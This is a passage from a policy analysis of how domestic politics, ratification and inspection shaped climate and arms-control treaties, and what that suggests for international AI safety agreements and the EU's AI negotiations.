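| Copenhagen, United States | About 17 per cent below 2005 by 2020 | None | Reports every two years, with review | Met in 2020, when the pandemic cut emissions |
| Copenhagen, EU | 20 per cent below 1990 by 2020 | Only through EU law | Reports every two years, with review | Met |
| Paris, United States | 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 by 2025 | Reporting only | Reports every two years, with review | Left twice |
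| Paris, EU | At least 40 per cent below 1990 by 2030, later 55 | Reporting, with the target binding in EU law | Reports every two years, with review | Still a party |

On these measures, the bloc did better each time with its own promises. It did worse at getting promises from others, because after Kyoto it never again persuaded another large emitter to accept a binding target.

### Elections, ratification and weak treaties

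*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) offers a possible explanation for why Gore accepted a target that the Senate was almost certain to reject, even if he judged the senators correctly. In its model, a government signs a treaty that requires the country to cut pollution or suffer a sanction, such as a trade penalty or a loss of reputation. A green party and a brown party then compete in an election, and the winner decides whether to comply.

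Suppose the green party puts the cost of compliance at 4, the median voter (whose vote decides the election) at 8, and the brown party at 12. With a sanction of 13, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer either. With a sanction of 11, only the green party would comply. The voter prefers compliance to the sanction, since 8 is less than 11, and so leans green. With a sanction of 5, again only the green party would comply, but the voter prefers the sanction and leans brown. A green government that cares enough about staying in office therefore chooses a sanction of about 11, and a brown government one of about 5. Either way, the country will break the treaty if the green party loses. A government that faced no election would sign either a strong treaty or none.

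The model also predicts that such treaties will be too ambitious, because a government that expects partial compliance sets a higher target to make up for it. Battaglini and Harstad think Kyoto fits the model. By one official's account, Gore expected climate policy to win votes in 2000. Canada's Liberal government promised a 6 per cent cut and ratified the treaty, but the Conservatives who won power in 2006 ignored the target, and Canada withdrew in 2011. This weakens the case that unified governments are more reliable, because a Canadian cabinet can ratify or leave a treaty without a binding vote in parliament, and a single change of government was enough to end the promise.

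The statistical evidence is mixed. Across 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, Battaglini and Harstad find that democracies sign more readily, as their model predicts. Their data on carbon dioxide emissions first suggested that treaties work better when democracies sign them, but the result reversed, in line with the model, once they controlled for fixed differences between countries. Their four Kyoto cases other than Canada also leave room for other explanations. In Downie's account of the White House in 2000, for instance, Gore avoided the issue that was supposed to help him win.

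In a model of two governments bargaining over contributions to a shared good such as a stable climate, elections can also push a government to promise more than it otherwise would, but ratification cannot. Suppose that without domestic politics each would agree to cut emissions by 10 units. A legislature that would accept no more than 6 can reduce the cut or block the deal. A legislature that would prefer 14 still votes for 10, because the alternative is no deal, so ratification never raises the cut above 10. Voters, however, can replace the government. If they want 14 and will vote out anyone who signs for less than 12, the government may negotiate for 12. The model links ratification to presidential systems like the American one and elections to the parliamentary systems of continental Europe. This fits the difference between the United States and the EU, though the result depends on voters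 not punishing a government that fails to reach a deal.

Governments that want less progress also have an advantage in the talks themselves. *Marching at the Pace of the Slowest* (Ward, Grundig and Zorick, 2001) models negotiations in which leaders such as the EU and the United States make proposals and try to influence veto players, including other countries and domestic lobbies. The model explains this advantage and why climate policy had changed so little. The advantage arises partly because a leader who prefers the status quo needs only one veto player to refuse, which is also why a bloc that votes by unanimity is easy to divide.

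### How far climate resembles AI safety

An AI safety agreement would share much of this structure. Each government would bear the burden of restraining its own companies, while other countries would get part of the benefit. A few parties would matter far more than the rest, as with emissions. By Milkoreit's figures, China, the United States, the EU and India together produced 55 per cent of world emissions in 2015.

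The largest difference between climate and AI safety is in what one defector can do. Every tonne of carbon counts the same, so when the United States left the Paris Agreement, the cuts made elsewhere still helped. Economists call a good of this kind, which depends on the total of all contributions, a summation good. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. If five countries each contribute 10 and one of them stops, a summation good falls from 50 to 40, while a weakest-link good falls from 10 to 0. Some AI risks look more like weakest-link problems. If one laboratory could build a system able to cause a global disaster, the caution of all the others would not protect anyone. Other risks, such as AI-enabled fraud, grow with the number of careless developers and are closer to emissions. How domestic constraints affect weakest-link goods is still an open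 question in the theory.

The EU's solution at Kyoto would therefore only partly work for AI safety. Germany's cuts could make up for Portugal's growth in emissions because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. But if a company could train its model in Portugal without safety tests, strict tests in Germany would not make up for their absence. A bloc could still divide up a total, such as a cap on computing power used for training, or share the cost of inspectors. Its weakest member would again determine how strict the minimum safety rules were.

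Pledges with later review also suit a slow problem better than a fast one. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that falls behind has years to catch up, and other countries have years to press it to do so. In Harstad's simplest model, where the others respond to cheating by ending cooperation, a country keeps its word if the chance of detection is at least 1/δ − 1, where δ is the value it puts today on one unit of benefit in the next period. A country that values next period's benefits at 90 per cent of today's complies if it has an 11 per cent chance of being caught. If it values them at 60 per cent, the chance has to be 67 per cent. A government that believed a few months of secret AI training would give it a lasting lead would care much less about losing cooperation afterwards, so it would take far more than biennial reports to make it keep its promise.

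## What does arms control show about division and inspection?

Rival governments have gone further in arms control than in any other field in letting each other's officials inside their plants and bases. Internal division could help or hinder such inspections. Legislators who distrust a rival may insist on sending inspectors there, but a ministry, a company or an ally may refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

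### Missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In December 1979 the NATO governments agreed to station 572 American missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands from 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. Only the two superpowers negotiated, but the Americans needed the five host countries to accept the missiles, and those countries' parliaments faced large peace movements. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, argues that Putnam's two-level account neglects the special dynamics among such allies, and adds a third level for them.

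At first the alliance's divisions gave Moscow a reason to wait. If the host parliaments refused the missiles, Moscow would be rid of them without giving up any of its SS-20s. The West German parliament approved deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day. They returned in 1985 with the first missiles in place, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a ban on all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. West Germany could still have spoiled the deal, because it owned 72 older missiles that carried American warheads and Moscow wanted them gone too. Helmut Kohl promised in August 1987 to scrap them, despite objections in his own party.

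In March 1987 the United States proposed very intrusive checks, including short-notice visits to suspicious sites anywhere. The Soviet Union had treated foreign inspectors as spies for decades, but it had accepted inspections of military exercises in 1986 and was now willing to go much further. In August the United States dropped the demand because its intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors at secret plants. It argued that a complete ban is easier to check than a limit, which is true to an extent, since one sighting of a banned missile proves a breach.

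The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was far stricter than any earlier arms agreement. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, 185 in all. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

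The Senate improved verification of the INF Treaty slightly. In May 1988 its leaders delayed the debate because the two governments disagreed about what inspectors could examine, and American and Soviet officials settled the points in writing within days. Senators approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, with a condition that stopped later presidents from reinterpreting it without the Senate's agreement. Inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when President Trump withdrew over a Russian missile that American intelligence had detected. He did not need the Senate's consent to leave.

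### What presidents pay for votes

Senators who doubt a treaty can ask for more inspectors abroad or for concessions at home. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) examined which presidents have to make concessions to win ratification and what they concede. Their model has a president, the senator whose vote decides ratification, and an expert senator whose endorsement the others follow. The president and the expert know whether the other country will keep the treaty, but the deciding senator doesn't.

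In the model, each politician adds the share of national resources left after military spending to the country's share of the two sides' combined military effort. A hawk gives the second share more weight. Suppose both countries spend 25 per cent of their resources on the military, and a treaty would cut both to 16 per cent. The table gives the totals for a senator who weights the second share at 1 and a dovish president who weights it at 0.64.

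| Outcome | Senator | Dovish president |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Both countries cut | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| Only their own country cuts | 1.23 | 1.09 |

A dovish president who wants to spend less on arms would sign a treaty even if he expected the other side to cheat, so a senator can't infer from his signature that the treaty is safe. A hawkish president would not sign a treaty he expected the other side to break, so the senator can trust his judgement.

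The dovish president can overcome this problem by offering the expert a concession in return for his endorsement. Suppose the expert shares the senator's weights but belongs to the other party and values a defeat for the president at 0.15. If the other country will comply, the treaty is worth 0.09 to the expert, so a concession worth 0.06 is enough. If it will cheat, he loses 0.02 from the treaty and needs a concession worth 0.17. The other senators can see the size of the concession and infer from a small one that the treaty is safe. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. It is usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover.

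They tested the idea on two pairs of treaties, each with one signed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat. Richard Nixon's 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union on missiles and missile defences each passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. The military chiefs got a new submarine and a bomber, programmes that Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". President Carter signed a broader treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, after cancelling that bomber. His staff had estimated he needed to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators. Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a reputation for military expertise, asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year instead of the 3 per cent Carter had requested. Carter resisted until December, when he announced growth of about 4 per cent. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the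 treaty from Senate consideration.

The later pair is more useful on inspection. In 2002 George W. Bush agreed with Russia that each country would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The treaty had no inspection system of its own and relied on one from 1991 that was due to expire in 2009. Senator John Kerry thought the treaty flimsy and tried to strengthen its verification, but the Senate rejected his proposal by 50 votes to 45 and then approved the treaty unanimously. Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 set a limit of 1,550 warheads and included new inspections. Obama promised $80 billion, later raised to $85 billion, to modernise nuclear weapons. His administration contacted the Republican Jon Kyl at least 30 times before Kyl came out against the treaty, and then won Bob Corker's endorsement instead. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

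Sceptical senators did not win any extra inspection of the other side in any of the four cases. Nunn raised questions about verification, but he mainly wanted a bigger defence budget. The senators who asked for more verification in 2003 were mostly doves, and they lost because the others trusted Bush. The premium also makes the American promise shallower, since new weapons partly replace those the treaty removes. Russia and the Soviet Union do not seem to have objected.

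These four cases cannot settle the question. Carter sought approval for his treaty during a worse international crisis than Nixon did, and New START's new inspections gave senators more to examine. Presidents also shape treaties with the Senate in mind, so Obama's negotiators may have insisted on inspections because they expected to need 67 votes. Across the 15 arms agreements that Kreps and colleagues list, the Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, but the difference is not statistically significant.

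Two other treaties on their list show how distrust over verification can affect ratification. In 1974 Nixon agreed with Moscow to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty only in 1990, by 98 votes to none, after the two governments had added a protocol that allowed measurements at the test site. But in 1999 the Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although the treaty provided for a worldwide network of sensors and on-site inspections. Bower (2008) describes the vote as a major setback for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some opponents doubted that the sensors would detect small explosions, but others wanted the United States to remain free to test, an objection that inspections could not have resolved.

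### Two blocs in Vienna

Between 1973 and 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, tried in Vienna to agree on lower troop numbers in central Europe. Nineteen states took part, and France refused. The United States wanted the talks partly because Senator Mike Mansfield was trying to halve American forces in Europe. The Senate rejected his proposal 61 to 36 in May 1971. While the talks lasted, presidents could argue that a unilateral withdrawal would throw away a bargaining chip, so they had little reason to finish them.

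The talks stalled over how many troops the Warsaw Pact had in the area. NATO's estimate was over 150,000 higher than the Pact's own figure, and neither side could prove its number without inspections. NATO's members also had trouble agreeing on limits, because West Germany would not accept a ceiling that applied only to its army. But the more important obstacle came from the Pact, which was the more united side. Moscow had the larger army, so it was the defending side, and division within the Pact was not the reason it refused to let inspectors count its troops.

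Moscow then changed its position. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000. New talks opened in March 1989 and produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 20 months. It limited each group of states to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

After the reductions, each state had to accept a yearly quota of inspections equal to 15 per cent of its "objects of verification", which were mainly the units and depots that held the limited weapons. It could not refuse an inspection of a site it had declared. Other states could also ask, less often, to inspect undeclared places. A state could refuse such a request, but it then had to reassure the others in some other way.

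By the time the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took effect in 1992, neither the Warsaw Pact nor the Soviet Union existed. The treaty survived because its 22 signatories had joined as individual states, and each was itself obliged to accept inspections. In May 1992, eight former Soviet republics divided up the weapons the treaty allowed the Soviet Union. A state could also make up to five inspections a year within its own group, so Poland and Hungary had a legal right to inspect Russian bases. Governments destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons under the treaty.

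The limits became outdated sooner than the inspections because they still assumed two blocs. As former Pact members joined NATO, Russia asked for national limits instead. Governments agreed on these in 1999, but NATO members would not ratify the new version while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and left in 2023. An AI agreement between blocs would face the same problem if members changed sides. It would probably last longer if each member state were individually obliged to accept inspections.

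### A bloc with its own inspectors

The European Community had nuclear inspectors before most of the world did. The Euratom treaty of 1957 lets Commission officials enter civil nuclear plants in the member states and punish a company that diverts material, in the worst case by taking over its management. When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, they wanted states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

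Five Community members resisted: West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They feared that inspectors from competing countries would steal commercial secrets. They also disliked that inspections would not cover France, which had nuclear weapons and stayed outside the treaty until 1992. Separate national checks would also have interfered with a common market in which uranium moved freely. The Soviet Union objected that inspections by Euratom alone would amount to NATO allies inspecting themselves.

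The compromise let states make their inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The five signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had such an agreement. They got one in 1973 and ratified the treaty in 1975. The agreement took effect in 1977, seven years after the treaty. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA checked Euratom's findings, watched some of its inspections and made some measurements of its own.

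The bloc won this concession by withholding ratification, as Schelling would have predicted. But Japan, a single state with a large nuclear industry, insisted on treatment no worse than Euratom's and got similar terms. Both probably had bargaining power because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons needed to include the countries most able to build them.

The arrangement seems to have helped inspection within Europe, where two inspectorates inspect the same plants and one of them can impose penalties. It also caused duplication and some rivalry, which the two agencies tried to reduce in 1992 by sharing work and equipment. The harm may have been greater outside Europe. West Germany and Japan also pressed for limits on routine inspections in the standard agreement that the IAEA offers all countries. Under that agreement, inspectors mostly visited declared sites and missed a secret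 programme in Iraq that came to light in 1991.

The IAEA responded with a stricter model text, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information. Four parties signed versions of it in 1998 but took different amounts of time to bring it into force.

| Party | Took effect | Time from signature |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 1999 | 1 year |
| China | March 2002 | 3 years and 3 months |
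| Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons | April 2004 | 5 years and 7 months |
| United States | January 2009 | 10 years and 7 months |

The two parties with the most veto holders were the slowest to approve the protocol. The comparison is rough, since China and the United States have nuclear weapons and accepted the protocol voluntarily. China's version was narrow. The American version covered much more but let the government exclude sites on national security grounds. The European version applied in full to the members without nuclear weapons, so the bloc's slower approval produced a deeper commitment than China's quick one did.

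### The Iran agreement

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China negotiated with it, and the EU's foreign policy chief coordinated them. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA got daily access to the main enrichment plant and could monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines for 25.

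Domestic politics gave the West part of its leverage over Iran. The American sanctions that hurt Iran most came from Congress, where the Senate voted 100 to 0 in 2011 for measures against Iran's central bank. The EU's decision to stop buying Iranian oil in 2012 required unanimity, and every government agreed, including Greece, which had relied on that oil. A unanimity rule does not prevent a bloc that is making demands from retaliating if its members want the same thing.

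Europe's separate seats also helped with verification. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA. A commission made up of Iran, the six governments and the EU then had seven days to decide by five votes of its eight, and Iran had three more days to comply, or 24 days in all. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had the five votes needed even if Russia and China sided with Iran. With one European seat, the commission would have had five members and the West only two votes. The negotiators might then have chosen another voting rule, so this comparison may overstate the value of the extra seats.

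Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear agreement to the Senate as a treaty. Under a special law, Congress could block it only by passing a resolution over his veto. In September 2015, 42 senators prevented a vote on such a resolution, which the other 58 wanted. A treaty would have needed 67 senators in favour. Iran knew how weak the promise was, because 47 Republican senators had written an open letter to its leaders in March, warning that the next president could cancel the deal.

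The warning was accurate. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump left the agreement in May 2018. The European governments and the EU stayed in, but they could not protect companies that traded with Iran from American sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. Melnick and Smith (2022) point out in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* that a demand to renegotiate is credible only from a leader who would rather walk away than keep the existing terms. Trump was such a leader, and they argue that his withdrawal strengthened hardliners in Iran. In 2021 Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who wanted more sanctions relief for the same deal.

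Iran also had veto holders. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the extra inspections unless sanctions were lifted, and the government stopped them two months later. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Another war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

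Inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and that the only plant the IAEA inspected in the latest quarter was the Bushehr power station. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

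### American and Russian limits since New START

New START had the Senate's approval and lasted for its full term, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended by five years in 2021. The treaty provided for 18 inspections a year, but both sides stopped them during the pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms talks include Britain and France, but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. In January 2025, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. It had high confidence only that there had been no large breach.

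New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that the United States had not replied to Putin's offer to observe the limits informally for another year. There is no longer any legally binding limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported no sign by late September that either had deployed more warheads or launchers than the treaty allowed. But the two sides no longer exchange data, and NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, warns that this makes it easier for each to assume the worst about the other.

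The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). No two-party or three-party negotiations on limits are under way, according to the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Washington wants China included in the talks, and Moscow wants Britain and France included. A divided Senate explains little of this, because an informal promise to stay under the old limits would probably not have needed its vote.

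### Who asks for inspectors and who refuses them

The arms agreements compare as follows on the four measures of strength.

| Agreement | Depth | Bindingness | Verification | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Two countries gave up a whole class of missiles | Treaty | Short-notice visits and resident inspectors until 2001 | 31 years, until the United States left |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | More than 50,000 weapons destroyed or converted | Treaty | Yearly quotas of visits | Russia stopped taking part after 15 years |
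| Euratom's agreement with the IAEA, 1973 | Modest, since its members without nuclear weapons already had Euratom inspections | Treaty | Two inspectorates | Still in force |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | Large cuts in enrichment | Political promise, which the UN Security Council endorsed | Daily access to the main plant | The United States left within three years |
| New START, 2010 | Modest cuts in deployed warheads | Treaty | 18 visits a year until 2020 | Full term, but the inspections ended early |

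Distrustful ratifiers make a treaty without inspections harder to approve, as the long delay in ratifying the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty suggests. They seem to have most of their influence before a government signs. After a treaty is signed, American senators have clarified inspectors' rights and secured funding for weapons, but they have seldom won more inspections. If they trust the president, as they trusted Bush, they may not ask for any.

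The evidence that veto holders block inspections at home is at least as good. The American agencies and companies that objected in 1987 had no formal veto, yet the United States dropped a demand that the Soviet Union was ready to meet. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions, including one that required a search warrant if a site's owner refused entry. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Other governments can cite that law to justify keeping inspectors out of their own plants.

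Both effects apply when inspections are reciprocal. Suppose A's legislature wants at least 10 inspections a year in B, and A's ministry will admit no more than 5. If both countries must accept the same number, no deal is possible. Quotas proportional to the number of sites, as in the CFE treaty, could solve this. If B has 100 large data centres and A has 50, a quota of 10 per cent means 10 inspections in B and 5 in A, which both the legislature and the ministry can approve. This works only if the country that must accept more inspections has more data centres.

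Open societies are also easier to watch without inspectors. During the Cold War, Soviet officials could read American defence budgets and transcripts of congressional hearings, while the Americans had to estimate Soviet missile numbers from satellite photographs. The Americans therefore stood to learn more than the Soviets from inspections on equal terms, which helps explain why Moscow refused them for so long. A divided party's openness makes its promises easier to trust, but leaves it with less new information to offer in exchange for access to a closed party.

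Division and openness often go together, but one does not guarantee the other. Iran has contested elections and a parliament that has ended inspections, yet it hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group exposed it in 2002. American openness does not extend to classified laboratories, and a company's unreleased AI models are nearly as well hidden. A single decision-maker can also choose to accept inspectors. Gorbachev made the largest change in the history of inspection by reversing Soviet policy within about two years, and no Soviet parliament could have stopped him. Putin ended Russian cooperation with inspectors just as easily.

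## What has the EU secured in AI negotiations so far?

No international AI agreement yet gives one government the right to inspect another's laboratories or data centres. The EU has helped to negotiate one AI treaty, taken part in UN talks on autonomous weapons and signed the declarations of four AI summits. It has usually wanted stricter rules than the United States, and it passed its own law, the AI Act, in 2024.

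### A treaty with a choice about companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU but including all 27 EU members. Between 2022 and March 2024 it drafted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to stop AI from undermining human rights and democracy. Eleven outside governments took part, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, according to Data Phoenix. In November 2022 the EU's member governments gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate for the EU and told it to keep the treaty in line with the draft AI Act. The EU therefore had one negotiator, and its governments could decide by qualified majority.

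The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies as well as public authorities. The United States wanted to leave companies out unless a country chose to include them, and Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan leaned toward the same position. The United States had no general law on AI companies, so a duty to regulate them would probably have needed an act of Congress. A president could have carried out a treaty on federal agencies with much less help from Congress.

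Article 3 of the final text requires each party to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies working for them. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices so far. The EU and Norway will apply the obligations to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures.

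This outcome is close to the one Meunier's model predicts for a demanding bloc that votes by majority, an agreement on roughly the opponent's terms. The Americans gave some ground, since their opening position put no duty on countries that had not opted in. But a government can describe almost anything as an appropriate measure. Norway, a single state that also chose to cover companies, got the same clause as the EU.

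The treaty omits much that matters for AI safety. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so a company training a dangerous model could rely on the research exemption until it released the model. The United States demanded the security exemption, but EU member governments, notably France, also insisted that the AI Act exclude military and national security uses.

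The treaty is shallow for the EU by the measure Downs and colleagues use, because the EU declared that it would carry out its promise on companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. No other signatory has to adopt anything like the Act, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated the signing with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", as Eunews reported.

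The treaty's verification is weak too. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done, and a conference of the parties discusses how the treaty is working. Each party also needs independent oversight at home. The treaty has no foreign inspections or penalties, and a party can leave on about three months' notice.

By late October 2026 the EU and 20 countries had signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, 20 months after the signing.

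The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect only when five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's members. The EU joined on behalf of its member states, as it did with the interim Mercosur agreement, and so avoided 27 national ratifications. But the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its member states has signed separately. The three ratifications must therefore come from the organisation's other 19 members. Fifteen of them have signed and none has ratified.

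The United States has not ratified the treaty either. At Kyoto, other governments accepted American terms, and the Senate never voted on the result. In the AI negotiations, the Europeans also accepted a weaker text, partly to keep the Americans in, and have so far received only a US signature. The EU's 27 members and their neighbours could have written a stricter treaty among themselves, but it would have covered few of the companies that build the most capable models.

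### Autonomous weapons and the unanimity rule

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. All 27 EU members are parties and speak for themselves. The EU is an observer, and its members must agree unanimously on a joint foreign policy position.

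No EU government leads the group that wants to ban all autonomous weapons. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) lists Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands as leading supporters of a "two-tier approach". This approach would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the others, through a treaty or softer rules.

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in October 2026 in proposing 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. The same three EU members and Malta co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI weapons a year earlier, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In 2023, France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration, while Poland favoured basic standards, according to PISM, a Polish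 foreign policy institute.

In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, announced that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft from the talks. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025) lists them, and 14 are EU members. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the list.

Those 14 governments represented over 70 per cent of the EU's population, enough to meet the population requirement for a qualified majority, but they were one short of the required 15 states. The Netherlands may have stayed out because it was chairing the talks. If it had joined, and if the EU decided such matters by majority, the EU could have called for negotiations as a bloc.

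The joint position, which required unanimity, was much vaguer. In a working paper, the European Union (2025) and eight neighbouring countries called for human judgement and control over these weapons, supported the two-tier approach and expected "concrete results by the end of 2026", but did not ask for a treaty. *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), referred only to "possible prohibition and regulation". Some members did not want the EU to interfere in defence. Others wanted a ban and feared that a joint position would make it harder to build coalitions with countries outside Europe.

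The weapons talks come close to the case missing from Meunier's trade examples, in which the EU wants change but needs unanimity to ask for it. The EU never demanded a treaty, and the members who wanted one pursued it separately.

Proximity to Russia may explain some of the reluctance. Al-Monitor (2026) noted that the talks took place as several European governments were withdrawing from the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats. Poland and the Baltic states were among them, and a government that wants mines on its border may also want autonomous weapons there. Finland also left the landmine treaty, but it signed the call for negotiations.

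### Five days in Geneva

The parties met in November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert talks. Russia began by trying to restrict the EU's right to speak. The week before, two smaller meetings under the convention had ended without an agreed agenda because Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and only in a "non-politicised manner". Russia objected that the EU used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, replied that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

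Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, made the main proposal. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority supported it.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. On Thursday evening "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning governments were still to negotiate under the text, but by half past three they were only to "elaborate" an instrument, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

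The result is a mandate for the expert group to work by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Governments will then decide whether its text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Jurist also reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

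Delegates said informally that Russia was playing a two-level game, because the head of its delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, a state with very few veto holders was using Schelling's tactic of claiming to be constrained at home. It is hard to attribute the outcome to this tactic, though, since Russia could have refused without giving a reason.

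European division had little to do with the result either. With a single European seat, the convention would have had 102 parties instead of 128, and Russia could still have blocked consensus. Russia could also have blocked it if the EU had unanimously demanded a treaty.

Europe's separate seats would be an advantage in another procedure. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can have the UN Secretary-General convene a conference to negotiate a protocol, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. The EU's members could supply 27 of the 65. By September, 70 parties had accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), though some had not said that the result should be binding. Russia and the United States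 could decline to join any resulting protocol. Creutz thinks advocates of strict rules would get further with the great powers through softer instruments.

### Signatures at four summits

The AI summits created no legal duties, so the EU could sign their declarations without national ratification. It signed all four main declarations, and some member states also signed separately.

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Who did not | What outsiders could check |
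|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None of the countries attending | Whether a promised scientific report appeared, which it did |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU. A ministers' statement had 27 countries and the EU | China signed neither text | Whether 16 companies published safety policies |
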